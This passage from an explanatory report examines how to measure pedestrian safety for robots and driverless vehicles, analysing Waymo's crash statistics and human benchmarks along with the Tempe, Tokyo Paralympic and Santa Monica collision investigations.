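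The trial record should also show who was closing the gap before each contact. In simulations of a service robot among ten pedestrians, *TASC* (2026) found that about one episode in six ended in a collision with a person. The pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot in 78 per cent of these collisions, and the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s in 38 per cent. Making the robot stop whenever a collision was less than two seconds away raised the collision rate from 17.4 to 30.9 per cent, because people walked into the stationary robot. *TASC* reports that these rates depend on how weakly the simulated pedestrians yield. But in a real trial, contact logs alone would not distinguish a vehicle that drives into people from one that stops where they are about to walk, and these faults need different repairs.

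Braking events show how often the planner had no better option. Gupta and colleagues count sudden stops in simulation, along with the time the robot spends standing still, and a vehicle can log both automatically. The more often the golf cart's emergency brake engaged, the more the cart's safe driving depended on the brake rather than the planner.

Trial reports should give the cause of each human intervention and the rule the operator followed. The Munich team's 49 takeovers would be far more informative if each were labelled with a cause, such as "kerb", "pedestrian" or "lost position". *AURA* reports interventions per 100 metres, which makes trials of different lengths comparable, provided that operators step in for similar reasons. With the same planner, a nervous operator intervenes more often and has fewer near misses than a relaxed one, so interventions and near misses should be interpreted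 together.

Each of these figures should appear with the speed cap and the time the vehicle spent at each speed. Lowering the cap from 1.5 to 1 m/s cuts the stopping distance by about two-fifths, with the same delay and braking as before. That alone could reduce near misses by more than any change of planner, and a reader unaware of the cap could credit the planner with the improvement.

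## What deployed vehicles and crash investigations show

Driverless taxi fleets can supply the long records that plaza trials lack. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Documents about individual crashes sometimes include what the software predicted about the person the car hit.

### Seven crashes against 93

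In its June 2026 update, with data to the end of March, Waymo reported 6 crashes that injured a pedestrian over 220.6 million miles. Average human drivers would have had an estimated 81 over the same distance in the same places. The September release adds three months and 51 million miles, which brings the totals to 7 for Waymo and an estimated 93 for human drivers. The reduction is 93 per cent in both releases.

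Waymo counts a crash regardless of who was at fault or how slight the injury was. The table gives the September figures. The last column is a 95 per cent interval calculated from the counts, treating the human figure as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
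| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Seven crashes are few enough that the long-run average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14, but even 14 is far below 93. Waymo gives no separate rate for deaths because its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

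The weaker number is the 93, since nobody observed those crashes. They are an estimate of what would have happened.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The estimate starts with police crash records and traffic volumes for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. Crash rates differ from one neighbourhood to the next, so Waymo weights each area by the share of its own driving done there. It also raises the injury figures to allow for crashes that never reach the police, which the US road-safety regulator puts at 32 per cent of injury crashes. In simplified form, the expected number is

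$$E = \frac{1}{0.68}\sum_i m_i r_i$$

where $m_i$ is the distance Waymo drove in area $i$ and $r_i$ is the rate of police-recorded crashes there.

Suppose human drivers in a city have 0.4 recorded pedestrian injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 0.1 in the suburbs, and split their mileage evenly between the two, so the city average is 0.25. If a taxi fleet does 80 per cent of its driving in the centre, the human rate for the same mix of driving is 0.34. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would then have 3.4 recorded crashes, or 5 after correcting for unrecorded ones. Using the city average would have given 3.7 after the same correction and made the fleet look worse than it was.

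The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Dropping it would lower the expected number of pedestrian crashes from 93 to about 63 and the estimated reduction from 93 to 89 per cent. The difference would disappear only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

The choice of benchmark matters more when comparing cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes of all kinds is similar in all three cities, at 0.56 per million miles in Phoenix, 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmarks are 1.95, 6.71 and 2.49 respectively. The reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and only 71 per cent in Phoenix, although Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix.

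### Outside criticism and Waymo's replies

The usual objections, as Quartz summarises them, are that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance, that severe crashes are too rare to give large counts, and that most of the data come from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that its crash counts come from reports that federal rules require it to file, that anyone can download the figures and repeat the calculation, and that journals have peer-reviewed the method. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, whom Waymo quotes in *From the road* (2026), thinks the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions.

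TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an outside check published in July 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers. This supports Waymo's general claim, though with a smaller margin, but the figures cover all crashes, not specifically those involving pedestrians. The institute also has some connection to Waymo, whose data page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners.

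A more basic objection to comparing autonomous vehicles with all human drivers is that this group includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. A car can have a lower crash rate than the group and still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo accepts this distinction and says it aims to measure the effect on present traffic. Nobody can calculate a crash rate per mile for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo also lacks the mileage data to adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

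Some critics suggest that Waymo's cars injure fewer people because they often drive empty. That could explain part of the fall in injuries overall, but not the fall in injured pedestrians, who are outside the car.

Another rule, which matters more for pedestrians, is that Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police data leave out vehicles that nobody hit. The comparison would therefore miss someone who breaks a wrist jumping out of a Waymo car's way, or a collision between other vehicles that a Waymo car provoked by stopping suddenly.

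### What street mileage leaves open for a plaza

These are the strongest real-world figures available for any automated vehicle near pedestrians, but they provide little evidence about planning in a crowd. Nearly all the driving is on streets, where kerbs and crossings keep most people out of the car's path, whereas nothing separated pedestrians from the vehicle on the Singapore plaza.

The rates are also per mile instead of per encounter. Seven injuries would mean one in 39 million encounters if a Waymo car met one pedestrian per mile, and one in 390 million if it met ten. Most encounters would be with people walking along a pavement, who are easy for any planner to handle. A record of how often people stepped into the road ahead, and what the car did then, would be far more informative.

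Waymo does not publish enough detail about its planner to show whether it searches a belief tree, so its safety record is not evidence for or against that method. Even if the design were public, nobody could attribute the record to a single component, because the cars also have many sensors, follow speed limits, can consult remote staff and are never drunk or distracted. Waymo says its system targets speeding, impairment and distraction, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. A car with the same advantages but a crude planner might also injure far fewer pedestrians than the average driver does.

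Waymo could test one component separately in simulation, as Bai and colleagues did with their speed planner. Mileage totals cannot replace such a test because they combine many software releases.

### Hazards that crash counts miss

On a Friday morning at the end of August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing a street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Fisher saw a Waymo car that had been waiting at a stop sign begin to move into the junction just as she stumbled. He pushed her empty stroller between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. Fisher believes she could easily have been killed. Waymo replied that its sensors had detected both pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before Fisher moved the stroller.

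Nobody was hurt, so the crash figures will not include the incident. It would not count as a near miss in the Singapore or Colorado simulations either, where the threshold was 1 metre or less. A distance of 4 metres could be comfortable or alarming, depending on the car's speed. With a delay of a third of a second and braking at 3 m/s², a car can stop within 4 metres from about 4 m/s (9 mph), so one moving slowly away from a stop sign would have had room to spare.

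The car's speed and planned path during those seconds would settle most of the dispute, but neither is public. If Fisher's account is right, the software may have expected the pair to keep walking and clear the road before the car arrived. A planner that infers intentions would need to allow for anyone in a crosswalk stopping in the road, and to raise that probability at once when a small child falls. If Waymo's account is right, the car did what it should but communication failed, since a parent cannot wait to find out whether a car has seen a child. Fisher noticed the car's pedestrian signal but acted anyway.

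Illegal passes of school buses are a clearer example of danger without a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that had stopped to pick up pupils, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. In November the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over such violations, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Drivers must stop for these buses because a child may run out from in front of one, but crash statistics count an illegal pass as safe driving if the car hits no one.

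### Tempe, 2018: a crossing the software could not predict

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the investigators' finding that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. KQED gives the car's speed as 43 mph (19.2 m/s), so she was more than 100 metres ahead when the system detected her. But it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

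The reason is that the software's prediction of where something might go depended on how it classified it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, it could classify something as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, and Herzberg was not near one. The software instead kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it assumed she was travelling in the same direction as the car, in the next lane. The investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2019).

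According to *Blind Spot*, an article about the crash, the software also reset its tracking every time the classification changed, so it failed to recognise that Herzberg was moving into the car's path. About 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary obstacle. Moments later it reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned that plan.

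In the terms of a hidden-intention planner, the list of possible destinations did not include the one Herzberg was walking to, so no sensor reading could have raised its probability. Even if the list had included it, the repeated resets would have made it harder to infer.

Starting with even a small probability that the pedestrian would cross would have made a large difference. Suppose the planner gives a 2 per cent probability that an object beside the road will cross it at 1.2 m/s, and 98 per cent that it will not move sideways. With readings three times a second and errors of 0.15 metres, each sideways step of 0.4 metres is about 35 times as likely if the object is crossing as if it is not. The probability of crossing rises to 42 per cent after one step and 96 per cent after two. Measurements at 100 metres may be much rougher. With errors of 0.4 metres, the probability would still pass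 10 per cent after four steps, or 1.3 seconds, leaving 4.3 seconds before impact. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s² after a delay of a third of a second would have stopped the car within the distance it covered in 3.5 seconds at its original speed.

The car failed in braking as well as in prediction. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had turned off emergency steering and braking because those systems behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only when a crash was already imminent, and then only gradually. According to KQED, the software recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 m/s² a third of a second later would have cut the speed at impact from 43 to about 23 mph. A better belief about Herzberg would have helped early on, but in the last second the car needed emergency braking to be enabled.

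Uber relied on a safety driver to take over, but the driver was watching a video. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. That timing fits the estimate above. But this is Uber's own claim about one replayed scene, and the developers revised the software knowing what had gone wrong.

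### The Paralympic village, 2021: a person who could not see the vehicle

The collision most similar to the plaza problem happened on 26 August 2021, when a Toyota e-Palette automated shuttle moving at walking pace hit the judo competitor Aramitsu Kitazono at a crossing in the athletes' village of the Tokyo Paralympics. Kitazono, who is visually impaired, had minor injuries but missed the competition.

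Toyota said at the time that the shuttle had stopped at a junction and was setting off again at 1 or 2 km/h, with an operator on board using a joystick. The company said the sensors detected Kitazono and triggered the automatic brake, and the operator also applied the emergency brake, but the shuttle touched Kitazono before it stopped.

A lower speed could hardly have prevented the collision. From 2 km/h, with a delay of a third of a second and braking at 3 m/s², a vehicle stops in about 24 centimetres. Someone walking towards it at 1.2 m/s covers another 62 centimetres in that time, so braking can fail only when the person is already within about 0.9 metres. The decision to move off with someone that close was what mattered. Because the operator had a part in that decision, the collision is also weak evidence about the quality of the automated planner.

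The case is more useful as a test of the pedestrian models. PORCA, which assumes that people do most of the avoiding at close range, would have predicted that Kitazono would step aside. A planner could infer Kitazono's destination correctly and still make this mistake, because the unobserved fact that mattered was whether Kitazono knew the shuttle was moving.

A belief-tree planner can also track the probability that a pedestrian has noticed the vehicle. In an invented example, the planner starts with a 90 per cent probability that the person has noticed. People who have noticed keep walking at the same speed in 30 per cent of readings, and people who have not noticed do so in 95 per cent. After two readings with no change of pace, the probability that the person has noticed falls to 47 per cent, and the sensible action is to stay stopped. Real figures would have to come from recordings that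 include blind and deaf pedestrians, whom the usual plaza recordings do not identify.

### Santa Monica, 2026: a child behind stopped cars

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), braked and struck her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

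Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's account confirms the starting speed and the braking but gives no impact speed. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

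Assuming a braking rate of 7 m/s², Waymo's claim implies that its car began braking about 0.3 seconds before an alert driver would have. The car needed 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, while a driver who hit the child at 14 mph would have braked for 1.3 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. An advantage of that size is plausible, and the benefit is real, since a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

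The calculation starts when the child appeared, with both drivers already doing 17 mph. An attentive person who had noticed a queue of parents' cars beside a school might have been driving more slowly. Under the same braking, a car at 6 mph needs about another half metre to stop. If the Waymo car had been travelling at 15 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped about half a metre short of the child.

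The crash happened about 40 feet (12 metres) past the point where the speed limit rose from 15 mph beside the school back to 25. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the published figures don't establish it. A car leaving the zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 within 9 metres by accelerating at about 0.7 m/s², an ordinary rate for a car that has just turned a corner.

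Predicting the child's destination would have helped little here, because the car could not detect her until she emerged. The planner would have needed a probability that an unseen child was between the stopped vehicles, and there was plenty of evidence that morning for raising it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The car had also just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

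Even a small probability would have justified slowing down. Driving 30 metres at 15 instead of 17 mph takes about half a second longer. In the reward function Luo and colleagues published for their scooter, the penalty is nearly 7,700 points for hitting someone at 6 mph and about 1.6 for half a second at a standstill. By that measure, slowing down would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a collision by more than about one in 5,000.

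A speed of 15 mph would not have been safe in every case. If the child had run out at 3 m/s with 1.5 metres between the queue and the car's path, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of a tenth of a second could be sure of stopping in time only if it was travelling at about 6 mph or less. A planner that uses probabilities would normally choose a speed between 6 and 15 mph, depending on how likely its designers thought a running child was.

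NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children around it. Its investigation, opened on 28 January, covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and will also examine how the cars behave in school zones and after an impact. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the car's decisions and to provide video showing its planned paths alongside its predictions for everyone nearby. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders cannot tell what probability, if any, the software gave to a child being hidden nearby. The NTSB had not announced a probable cause by September 2026.
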